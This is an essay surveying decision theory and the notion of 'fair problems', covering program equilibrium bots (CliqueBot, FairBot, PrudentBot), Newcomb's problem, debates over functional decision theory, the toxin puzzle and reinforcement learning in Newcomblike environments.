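The economist Ken Binmore suggested in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) that players modelled as computer programs could exchange their Gödel numbers before a game. A program's Gödel number is a whole number that encodes its text, like the number in the prime case. Binmore wanted players to cope with opponents who think differently. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he mentions the "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he would have won if the others had played correctly. Binmore still considered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational.

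Howard used Binmore's idea to design an imaginary tournament. The players wear masks, so they can't tell which individual they are playing, but each receives the other's program. If both players try to predict each other by simulation, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever moves. Howard's program, MIRROR, avoids this by comparing the text of the two programs. It cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects.

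Suppose there are five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect, and each program plays every other program once. A defector gets 1 point from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A MIRROR gets 2 points from each game against the other four MIRRORs and 1 from each game against the five defectors, for a total of 13.

MIRROR has to recognize its own text, but it can't contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solved this by writing the instructions twice, once as instructions and once in quotation marks. The program checks that its opponent consists of the quoted text followed by the same text in quotation marks. Preston McAfee had independently found the same result in 1984.

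Tennenholtz (2004) developed the idea into a general theory in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a program to a computer, which runs all the programs and lets each one read the others' code. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

Two copies of "if the two programs are the same, cooperate; otherwise defect" form such an equilibrium. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other program defects and that player gets at most 1. Later writers call the program CliqueBot.

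Tennenholtz also proved that exact copies can enforce any arrangement that gives each player at least as much as she could get if the others were trying to minimize her score. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1 point. The two players could therefore both submit the same program, which makes player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate 60% of the time. Player 1 averages 1.2 points and player 2 averages 2.4, but player 1 would get at most 1 by switching to another program.

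### What a comment costs

If one player adds a comment to her CliqueBot, the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 point instead of 2. Howard noticed that a few extra spaces would have the same effect. A population of such programs could split over such small differences into groups that cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. Howard remarked that this also happens in the real world.

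This isn't yet a clean case of a source-code-dependent payoff, because the edited program has a new policy. It cooperates with its new text and no longer with the old one. A cleaner case comes from a botched edit. Howard's program stores a copy of its text for comparison, and a careful programmer who adds a comment will also update the stored copy. A careless one may forget, and end up with a program that recognizes the original but not itself. Here is how the three versions do against the original:

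| Program | Opponent it cooperates with | Its move | Original's move | Its pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the original | cooperate | cooperate | 2 |
| Comment added, stored copy updated | the updated version | defect | defect | 1 |
| Comment added, stored copy not updated | the original | cooperate | defect | 0 |

The original and the botched version would make the same move against any opponent, so they have the same policy, yet one gets 2 points and the other gets nothing. A game against CliqueBot is therefore unfair in the technical sense, as the prime problem is.

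There is at least a good reason for CliqueBot to check its opponent's text. Any program with exactly the same text will cooperate too, so nobody can write a defecting program that passes the check. A program that cooperates with any program whose number is prime, which we can call PrimeBot, lacks this protection. A programmer could take a program that always defects, add comments until its number is prime, and get 3 points while PrimeBot gets none.

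Howard compared such labels to the "green-beard effect" in evolutionary biology. A gene might give its carriers a green beard and make them kind to others who have one. A mutant with the beard but without the kindness would then do very well. In Howard's tournament the label is the program itself, so no mutant can keep the label and change the behaviour.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied games in which each program receives only partial information about its opponent. A player has "undetectable deviations" if she can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move she prefers. The paper proves that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither picks a program at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so in the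 prisoner's dilemma both defect.

Primality is this kind of information. Suppose each program learns only whether the other's number is prime, and "always cooperate" and "always defect" each have prime and composite versions. Either player can then switch to a defecting program without changing what the other program learns, so primality can't support cooperation.

### FairBot

CliqueBot uses the text of its opponent's source code as a very strict proxy for behaviour. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that two CliqueBots cooperate only if their programmers have coordinated beforehand. In their 2014 paper, Barasz and colleagues described FairBot, which needs no such agreement. FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. In the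 idealized version, it searches proofs of every length.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it easily finds a proof that the program will cooperate. Assuming that PA proves only true statements, FairBot finds no such proof for a program that always defects, so it defects too. Under the same assumption, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

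Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and mutual defection seems to fit that rule equally well. The result follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if PA can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", then PA can prove X.

Suppose two people write FairBots in different programming languages, and let X be the statement that each FairBot cooperates with the other. The argument goes like this:

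1. Suppose PA can prove X. Then it can prove that the second FairBot cooperates with the first, and that the first cooperates with the second.
2. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. So X is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on what the two programs do when they find a proof. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if X is provable, then X is true."
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
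5. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote the 2011 problem about proofs, first showed this. The result depends on FairBot looking for a proof of cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues show that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs also swaps them in the outcome. So two programs that cooperate unless they can prove the other will defect both defect.

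Neither FairBot compares the other's text with its own, so adding a comment changes nothing. Barasz and colleagues proved this for a class of programs they call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about its opponent's moves against it and against certain simpler programs. If PA can prove that two opponents always make the same moves, a modal agent treats them alike, because a proof that one cooperates can be combined with the proof that they act alike to prove that the other cooperates. CliqueBot treats the original and the botched copy differently, so it isn't a modal agent.

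FairBot has a weakness that Binmore would have disliked, which is that it cooperates with programs that would have cooperated anyway. PrudentBot, another modal agent, fixes this with a second condition. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this second proof in PA+1, the stronger system that assumes PA is consistent. These are the points each program earns:

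| | Exact copy | Copy with a comment | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Barasz and colleagues respond to readers who may see FairBot's generosity as a virtue with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could have mutated into something worse and didn't, but nobody thinks the patient should reciprocate by infecting his friends.

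### Behaviour and provable behaviour

FairBot isn't a perfectly fair opponent either, because it responds to what PA can prove rather than to its opponent's behaviour. A program that cooperates only if PA is consistent will in fact always cooperate, but PA can't prove this, so FairBot defects and the program gets nothing, while a program that just outputs "cooperate" gets 2 points.

A FairBot on a real computer has to stop searching for a proof at some point, so how the code is written matters more. Duclaux and colleagues study a version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which considers only proofs up to a given length. DupocBot defects even against a cooperative opponent if the opponent's code is so convoluted that the shortest proof of its cooperation is over the limit.

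Simulation avoids this problem if there is a way to stop the endless regress. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, without simulating its opponent. The rest of the time, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations within simulations. The chain ends when one run cooperates without simulating, which takes 20 runs on average. Every earlier run then copies that move, so the two programs always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program averages 0.95 points instead of 1.

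This opponent is fair in the strict sense. Like the worlds in the 2011 typed scheme, it runs the other program without examining how it works, so any two programs with the same policy have the same expected payoff against it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this approach also works against programs that are hard to interpret.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues observe that an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. Even modal agents can punish a program for how it plays some other game. The enemy of theory Q can therefore appear in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, without any predictor or boxes.

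### Who is choosing?

A running CliqueBot cannot affect whether its text matches its opponent's, just as program 1011 cannot affect whether 1011 is prime. The programmer who submitted it could affect the match, because her possible actions are the programs she could submit. Her payoff is an ordinary function of the two players' submissions, found by running each program on the other's text and looking up the two moves in the payoff table.

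Tennenholtz describes the game this way, with programs as the strategies that players choose. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, likewise define program equilibria as equilibria between the designers of the agents. With the opponent's program fixed, the programmer faces an action-determined problem in the 2010 sense, because she gets the same payoff for a given file whether she wrote it after months of thought or copied it from a friend.

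A programmer and her program can reach different conclusions even if both follow CDT. If the programmer expects her opponent to submit CliqueBot, she will submit the same CliqueBot, because it will get her 2 points and any other program would get her at most 1. But a program that follows CDT and is already running against its copy will defect. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein's agent has reason to become a cooperator before it is copied but not afterwards.

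A two-boxer can therefore accept program equilibrium without changing his view of Newcomb's problem. Howard's tournament also contains a Newcomb's problem. He imagined a program on a fast computer that correctly predicts what slower programs will do and makes the same move. A slower program gets 2 points against it by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A programmer who knows this will write a program that cooperates, whichever decision theory she follows, but a slower program that is already running and follows CDT will defect.

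Economists have long studied payoffs that depend on how a player's machine works. Rubinstein (1986) analyzed a repeated game in which players choose simple machines to play for them. The players care first about their average payoff and then about having a machine with as few internal states as possible. Under these preferences, cooperation can't be the outcome of an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. Part of the reason is that a player has no use for a state that only threatens punishment and is never used, so she removes it, which also removes the threat. Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* reduces payoffs according to how long the programs take to run. These payoffs depend on more than the moves, but the players have little reason to object, since they chose the machines.

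### Padding for the prime dollar

The prime problem also becomes an ordinary decision for a programmer who can change the file before anyone checks it. For a program of 10,000 binary digits, about one number in 6,931 is prime, so she will need about that many tries on average if she adds random comments and tests each result. If each try costs *c* and the prize is *R*, she should do this when *R* is greater than 6,931*c*.

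Suppose each try takes one second on a computer that costs five cents an hour. The average search takes just under two hours and costs about 9.6 cents, so it is well worth doing for a dollar prize. She has an even chance of finishing within about 4,800 tries, and about one chance in twenty of needing more than 20,700. Even after 10,000 failures she has no reason to stop, because she still expects to need another 6,931 tries and the prize is worth more than they will cost.

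Random padding isn't worth it for a prize of five cents. But an even number of this size can't be prime, so she can halve the work by testing only odd numbers. This lowers the average cost to about 4.8 cents, slightly less than the prize.

An agent that can rewrite its own code before the check is in nearly the same position, but its original code still matters. If two agents both add comments until their code is prime, and only one starts with prime code, that one gets the full dollar while the other spends 9.6 cents on average to make its code prime. The ability to rewrite their code reduces the difference between them from a dollar to about ten cents.

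Under both CDT and evidential decision theory, the programmer should pad her file whenever the prize is worth more than the search. The file could implement either theory, or any other, so she can win the dollar without learning anything about which theory her program ought to follow.

She would have to install the alphabetical rule to win at the Alphabetical Box. That would benefit her only if her program faced that predictor often enough to make up for the rule's bad choices elsewhere.

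A predictor could also pay programmers according to the number of folds in their brains, whatever files they submit. A programmer would then have no more control over her payoff than a running program has over whether its code is a prime number.

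## Functional decision theory and the objections to restricting the problems, 2017 to 2019

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a replacement for both CDT and EDT. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. If a twin or a predictor computes the same function, the agent assumes the twin or predictor will get the same result. It therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

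Their main argument for FDT is that its followers end up with more of what they want. They claim only that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They grant that any theory can do worse than its rivals in unfair problems, since a mind reader could give a million dollars only to followers of EDT, or only to people who would two-box in some other game.

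This restriction determines which losses count as evidence against a theory. Losing in Newcomb's problem counts against CDT because the predictor responds to which boxes people take, but losing to a predictor that punishes agents for using FDT doesn't count against FDT. The argument from earnings would fail without this restriction. Even with it, the claim that FDT never loses in a fair problem is a conjecture. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that they couldn't construct an "intuitively fair" problem in which FDT loses, and that they would like a formal criterion of fairness so that they could test the claim.

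A footnote shows why they need one, describing a game that punishes anyone who does the same thing as a copy of Fiona, their imaginary FDT agent. This is the evil game from 2012, now aimed at FDT. The game is fair by their own wording because the outcome depends only on what the player does, yet Fiona always loses. They think it is intuitively unfair to her, and suggest comparing her result with that of Carl, who follows CDT, in a matching game against a copy of Carl.

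With two buttons this works well, because each of them gets $1 against their own copy. It works less well for drnickbone's box game, in which the predictor fills box B if and only if a simulated agent would take only that box:

| Agent the predictor simulates | Fiona gets | Carl gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Carl | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Carl does at least as well as Fiona in each row. But Fiona gets $999,000 more against her own copy than Carl gets against his. Carl could fairly complain that the matching game replaced a full box with an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know a principled, general way to match up such games.

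### Two ways to compare earnings

Schwarz, one of the paper's academic referees, published his objections after the journal rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he argued that whether FDT's followers do better depends on how we measure success. We can see this in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose 1,000 followers of each theory play, and the predictor is right about 99% of them. FDT's followers take only box B whatever they see, and CDT's followers take both boxes.

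| | Sees a million in box B | Sees an empty box B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| CDT | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

CDT's followers always end up $1,000 ahead of FDT's followers who see the same thing, but across all players, FDT's followers are $979,000 ahead on average. Schwarz thinks it is better to test both theories on the same choices, however people came to face them, and he says that selfish CDT agents generally do better on this test. He admits that he can't prove it is the right test. The restriction to fair problems can't settle which test is right, because it selects problems without specifying how to score them.

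Schwarz also describes a person who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. FDT recommends refusing, because people who predictably refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz thinks that is irrelevant to someone who has already received one. A forum reader called dxu replied that the victim may only be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction, and probably is one if she refuses. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself.

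A year later MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, made a similar objection with a higher-stakes example. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She left a note saying that she predicted you would. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion.

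FDT recommends taking the left box, even with the bomb in it. Someone who would always take the left box nearly always finds no bomb there and saves $100, so this policy has the better expected outcome unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill replies that the agent can see the bomb. He proposes that anyone who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the best one, and he considers this one of the most basic requirements on a decision theory.

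In the comments on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski, who had read a draft, compared the person facing the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds and complains when it loses. But unlike the gambler, who can no longer withdraw his bet, the person facing the bomb can still take the right-hand box, so a critic can accept Demski's odds and still take it. Other readers pointed out that by MacAskill's principle, Parfit's hitchhiker shouldn't pay the driver once he is home.

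Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that counts more strongly against CDT. Death has perfectly predicted which of two cities Carl will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. For a dollar, Carl can buy a truly random coin that gives him a 50% chance of escaping. If he values survival at a million dollars, the coin is worth $499,999 more than it costs. But Carl follows CDT, so when he considers going to either city, he treats Death's location as unaffected by his choice. He therefore acts as if the better city already gives him at least a 50% chance of survival, and he refuses the coin.

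Schwarz denies that CDT gets this sort of case wrong. Levinstein and Soares later defended FDT with new cases in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). In one case, they think the best action is one that CDT rules out because another action does better in every possible state of the world. A causal decision theorist will probably deny that such an action is best.

### Did they choose the problems to suit the theory?

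Schwarz also objected to the definition of fairness, asking what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behaviour. If it means that behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. Followers of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome also depends on what is already in box B, which the player can't control. They might prefer a class such as action-determined problems, which refer only to acts already taken. Schwarz thought that FDT did best only on a peculiar reading of "depends" that suited it.

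An example from MacAskill helps test this charge. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Suppose equal numbers of Scots and English people play, 90% of the Scots and 10% of the English one-box, and the predictor fills box B for every Scot and nobody else. One-boxers then average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, the same as with a mind reader who is right 90% of the time. But every player would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one.

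On the most natural reading, FDT recommends taking both boxes here, because the predictor isn't responding to anyone's decision function. MacAskill thinks this removes much of FDT's appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her predictions. Several readers thought two-boxing was obviously right. The game is also unfair, because a Scot and an Englishman with the same policy get different payoffs.

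The charge of favouritism is partly right, because FDT distinguishes predictions that depend on the agent's decision function from those that merely correlate with it, and the definition of a fair problem separates games in much the same way. But a defender can explain this without favouritism. The mind reader would have given a Scot less if he had been a two-boxer, while a predictor that goes by nationality would have given him the million anyway. Two-boxers won't think this difference matters.

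A narrower class of problems wouldn't guarantee that CDT wins. Read literally, the evil game is action-determined, and Carl, the CDT agent, loses it when CDT is the target. Both sides need some way to discount games that use a copy of their own agent, whichever class they prefer.

Yudkowsky and Soares think their opponents are begging the question, because one can say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality only by assuming that one-boxing is irrational. MacAskill says Yudkowsky and Soares beg the question too, because the theories disagree about how to calculate expected utility, and so one can't show that FDT is right by saying that it gets the most expected utility in the standard cases.

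Demski answered by using a setting that has no unfair problems. A single-player game can be drawn as a tree of chance events and choices, with payoffs at the ends of the branches. Such a tree has no place to record how the player's program works. UDT, a close relative of FDT, picks the policy with the highest expected payoff as calculated before the game starts. Demski thought this gave a clear meaning to the claim that UDT does best. This approach avoids the charge of selecting problems to suit the theory, but Schwarz and MacAskill would still object to judging a choice by the odds before the game started.

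### Is there a fact about which algorithm a machine runs?

FDT's advice depends on whether the predictor is running the agent's algorithm, or something close enough to it. MacAskill doubts there is always a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the machine adds up the numbers and reverses the sign of the answer. If it means "positive", the machine does exactly what ours does. We can't determine which algorithm it is running by examining only the inside of the calculator.

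If the interpretation of a predictor's simulation is arbitrary, FDT's advice could depend on which interpretation we choose. One reader replied that we should match the outputs by their roles in the game. If a French simulation prints "une boîte" where the agent would say "one box", the two correspond. Differences in speed, weight and power consumption between the agent and the simulation matter only if payoffs depend on them.

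This reply deals with the calculators but leaves a worse problem. Most accounts of what it takes for a physical system to run an algorithm allow one system to run many at once. MacAskill noted that some part of the American economy might happen to have the same structure as FDT's algorithm. An FDT agent that imagined choosing differently would then have to imagine a different economy too. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must avoid this result, and considered the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

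This difficulty affects the definition of a fair problem less. We can show that a game is unfair by finding two agents that behave alike but get different payoffs, without knowing which algorithm either one runs. We do have to know what counts as taking a box, but anyone who describes the game has to settle that anyway. The enemy of theory Q has a harder task, because she must decide which people count as running theory Q. The prime game also needs a convention for encoding source code as a number, since different encodings give different numbers.

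### The toxin puzzle

MacAskill thinks much of the dispute comes from confusing what someone should do with what sort of agent it is best to be. He suggests that a causal decision theorist can answer both questions by looking at effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though it is better to be someone who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell and will treat you better.

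The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about this in 1983. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. He has a reliable machine for detecting intentions. You may keep the money even if you change your mind and don't drink. You aren't allowed to arrange a penalty for backing out or to have someone hypnotize you.

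You have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you know at midnight that you will have no reason to drink it in the afternoon, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. Kavka concluded that we can't form intentions just because having them would benefit us, since an intention to act depends on reasons for the act itself.

The toxin puzzle is unfair in the technical sense, because two people can both leave the toxin untouched and get different payoffs. If only one of them intended at midnight to drink it, and she later changed her mind, only she gets the million. If the billionaire instead paid people he predicted would drink it, the puzzle would be a version of Newcomb's problem, with a day's illness in place of the thousand dollars.

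The distinction between reasons to be a certain kind of agent and reasons to act explains the prime case without a rule about which problems to exclude. The dollar gives an agent a reason to want prime source code but no reason to press either button. Since a decision theory is meant to tell agents what to do, missing the dollar doesn't show that an agent's theory gives bad advice. The same reasoning applies to the apple-lover in the alphabet case.

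Two-boxers draw the same distinction in Newcomb's problem, so on its own it gives a one-boxer no way to treat that problem differently from the prime case. She also needs to show that in Newcomb's problem, a reason to be a certain kind of agent is a reason to act. The cases do differ in what the rewarded trait requires:

| Case | Trait that gets the reward | What an agent with that trait does |
|---|---|---|
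| Prime source code | having a prime number | anything |
| Alphabet case | following the alphabetical rule | picks whatever comes first in the alphabet |
| Toxin puzzle | intending at midnight to drink | drinks, unless she changes her mind |
| Newcomb's problem, perfect predictor | being someone who will take one box | takes one box |

A prime program can press either button and remain prime. But someone who takes two boxes can't have been the kind of person who will take one, so a one-boxer can argue that any reason to be that kind of person is a reason to take one box. The two-boxer will reply that this only shows that the trait and the act go together, as they do for Parfit's man who ignores threats.

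### Treating decision theories like medicines

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) sides with the one-boxers. He compares decision theorists' thought experiments to scientists' tests of medicines. The theorists have to decide what to vary. If they vary the act and hold fixed everything the act can't cause, including the prediction, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If they vary the theory people follow, the prediction changes too, and theories that recommend one-boxing earn about $999,000 more.

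Greene prefers to vary the decision theory while holding people's goals, abilities, beliefs and luck fixed. He finds it odd to say that the more rational of these people will do worse. He also excludes any experiment in which the reward depends essentially on the person's decision theory. If a demon kills followers of CDT, we learn nothing about how well CDT works. Similarly, a flu medicine isn't ineffective just because someone poisoned everyone who took it and no one who took the placebo.

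This rule excludes the alphabet case and the enemy of theory Q. It doesn't obviously exclude the prime case, because whether a program's number is prime isn't a fact about its decision theory. But we don't need to exclude that case, because every theory would earn about the same if the experimenter gave each one to many programs with randomly chosen comments.

Greene's rule also differs from FDT's idea of fairness. He says that if a prediction was made before the agent was born, the theory the agent adopts can't causally influence it, so the experiment tests whatever produced the agent instead. Yudkowsky and Soares don't exclude predictions because of when they were made. A problem with a long-dead predictor, like MacAskill's, could therefore be fair by FDT's standard but not by Greene's.

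The medical analogy has a limit. If poisoners always targeted people who took a certain flu medicine, researchers could still say that the medicine worked, but no sensible doctor would prescribe it. The same applies to Theory Q in a world that contains its enemy.

### Judging theories by the problems agents will meet

In a LessWrong discussion that Chris Leong started in 2019 about a problem in which the agent simulates its predictor, one participant doubted that anyone needed a class of fair problems. He suggested looking for the decision theory with the best trade-offs over the problems that we, or our AIs, can expect to face. Under that approach, a predictor who pays agents for having prime source code would matter only in proportion to the chance of meeting one.

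To try this with FDT and CDT, suppose agents sometimes play Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and sometimes meet an enemy of FDT, who plays by the same rules as the enemy of theory Q. FDT's followers get $1,000,000 in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 from the enemy of FDT. CDT's followers get $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and $1,001,000 from the enemy of FDT.

| Share of games against the enemy | FDT's average | CDT's average |
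|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 40% | $600,400 | $401,000 |
| 60% | $400,600 | $601,000 |

FDT is ahead of CDT as long as the enemy appears in less than about 49.97% of games. If we replace the enemy with drnickbone's simulation game, in which FDT earns only $1,000 less than CDT, FDT is ahead as long as at least one game in 999 is Newcomb's problem. Which theory is ahead depends on how often their followers meet each game, even though neither theory's advice changes.

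The same participant suggested combining theories. If one does well on problems like "agent simulates predictor" and another does well on everything else, a third theory could have the agent identify the type of problem and follow whichever theory does better on it. This works if the agent can identify the problem in time and the predictor responds only to the agent's choices. Against an enemy who punishes anyone whose program contains FDT, an agent that sometimes uses FDT might lose even when it follows CDT. Leong suspected that doing well on problems like "agent simulates predictor" meant doing badly on others.

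He also thought that theorists had learned something by studying classes of fair problems, since one such class had led to CDT and another to TDT. He considered building an agent that copes with unfairness a separate project. MacAskill similarly says that the theory he would want his child to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. Even in a friendlier world, he thinks she would do better with rough rules of thumb than by trying to calculate what any of the three theories recommends.

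Anyone who uses this approach still has to decide what counts as the same problem. In the transparent-box problem, Schwarz can give a full box to equal numbers of each theory's followers, and CDT's followers will get $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares can start before the prediction, when FDT's followers are much more likely to get a full box, and FDT's followers will get $979,000 more on average. No choice of weights is neutral between the two theories, because how often an agent sees a full box depends partly on its theory.

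The argument continued in 2026. In June a critic of FDT imagined a government that tortured everyone who believed in FDT. A defender replied that people called such problems unfair because anyone could invent a similar government to punish believers in any other theory. In July another forum writer, who thought the debate had reached an impasse, proposed treating FDT and related theories as theories of commitment.

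## Later attempts at an exact definition, up to 2026

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a formal criterion of fairness but had only an informal one. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Fair problem class*, which he last edited in January of that year, let payoffs depend on an agent's policy but didn't settle how much of the policy may count. A predictor might respond only to how likely the agent is to take each action in the current problem, or also to what the agent would do in other games or with different beliefs. Later writers have tried to make all of these versions exact.

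### Payoffs that depend on probabilities

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied algorithms that learn from experience which actions bring rewards. In the usual model, the reward depends on the current state of the world and the action taken. They let the reward also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

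Their example is a self-driving car. If the car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, the careful days may look better. But if the car is always careful and people know it, they cut in front of it. The reward for driving carefully today therefore depends partly on how often the car drives carefully.

A Newcomblike decision process has five parts:

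- a finite set of states;
- a finite set of actions;
- a rule T(s, a, π) for the next state, given the current state *s*, the action *a* and the policy π;
- a rule R(s, a, s′, π) for the reward, where *s′* is the next state;
- a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Both rules may involve chance, but neither takes the agent's source code as an input. This form therefore can't express the prime game or Drescher's problem, in which a weak predictor treats one-line and long-winded one-boxers differently. An environment may still use the code to find the policy. Bell and colleagues note that exact probabilities may be hard to extract from a program, but the environment can always estimate them by running the program many times.

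Nozick's rule about coin flips, which seemed to make the payoff depend on how the player decides, fits the definition fairly well. The predictor leaves box B empty whenever the probability of one-boxing is strictly between 0 and 1. The definition leaves out only Nozick's condition that the player randomizes consciously.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box with the same probability *p* with which the agent takes one box. With small numbers in place of the usual dollars, one-boxing earns 10*p* on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10*p*:

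| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The best policy is to always take one box. But a common type of learner estimates what each action earns and gradually shifts towards the action with the higher estimate. Two-boxing earns 5 more in every row, so the learner shifts towards two-boxing and its income falls from 7.5 to 5.

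Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner's estimates become accurate for every action, and it ends up choosing the actions with the highest estimates, then any policy it settles on must be strongly ratifiable. This means that every action the learner takes is the best one available to an agent with that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is strongly ratifiable.

A learner that stops trying some actions has to meet a weaker condition. The actions it still takes must do equally well, but those it has given up may do better. A policy that takes only one action always meets this condition, so a learner that gave up two-boxing early enough could settle on one-boxing.

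Some learners never settle on a policy. In the paper's version of the game, Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will be in by picking a city at random, using the same probabilities as the traveller. If surviving is worth 10, a traveller who goes to each city half the time gets 5 on average, and one who always goes to the same city gets nothing. The even mixture is the only strongly ratifiable policy. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and occasionally tries the other, never mixes evenly, so it keeps switching between cities.

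The proof that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists assumes that small changes in the policy's probabilities change the rewards only slightly. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, a game could give a larger reward the more likely an agent is to press left, but no reward if the agent is certain to press left. For any probability below 1, a slightly higher one would then be better.

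### Prejudice through a second game

These decision processes include only one agent's policy in one problem. The forum writer orthonormal had found no formal definition in the literature, and he wanted one that also covered games against opponents whose moves depend on how the agent would play in other games. One such opponent is PrudentBot, which bases its move partly on how the other program would play against one that always defects. The 2017 wording counts only behaviour in the dilemma at hand, so it classes a game against PrudentBot as unfair, but orthonormal thought the game should be fair.

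He thought a fair environment was easy to define. It is a function from the players' actions to their payoffs, with no access to anything else about them, such as the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma. But a fair environment can contain a prejudiced opponent, as when CliqueBot plays an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. So orthonormal listed the verdicts that a full definition should give:

| Case | Verdict |
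|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, or with 1% random error | fair |
| The predictor fills box B if she expects the player to consciously endorse one-boxing, whatever he will do | unfair |
| A prisoner's dilemma in which the players respond to each other's predicted moves in this game and in other fair ones | fair |
| The same, but they respond to predicted moves in unfair games | unfair |

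The player who endorses one-boxing might misunderstand the instructions and take both boxes. He would get $1,001,000, while someone who took both on purpose would get $1,000.

The last verdict is the hardest to secure. Suppose BlueEyedBot treats blue-eyed players as FairBot would, cooperating if it can prove that they will cooperate with it, and defects against everyone else. MetaBlueEyedBot ignores eye colour. It treats players as FairBot would if they would predictably cooperate with BlueEyedBot, and defects against the rest. Now let two FairBots play, identical except for their eye colour, which a comment in the code could record:

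| | Points against BlueEyedBot | Points against MetaBlueEyedBot |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-eyed FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| Brown-eyed FairBot | 1 | 1 |

The brown-eyed FairBot defects against BlueEyedBot only because BlueEyedBot won't cooperate with it. MetaBlueEyedBot then punishes FairBot for defecting. FairBot could get MetaBlueEyedBot to cooperate by cooperating with BlueEyedBot anyway, but then it would get nothing in its game against BlueEyedBot.

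Comparing policies doesn't reveal the prejudice. If a policy covers a program's moves against every possible opponent, the two FairBots have different policies, since only one of them cooperates with BlueEyedBot. MetaBlueEyedBot can therefore treat them differently and still give the same payoffs to programs with the same policy.

orthonormal's candidate definitions try to exclude MetaBlueEyedBot without excluding PrudentBot:

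- A **fair environment** takes an action from each player and returns a payoff for each, possibly with some randomness.
- An **agent** takes a fair environment and the list of players in it, including itself, and returns a probability for each of its actions.
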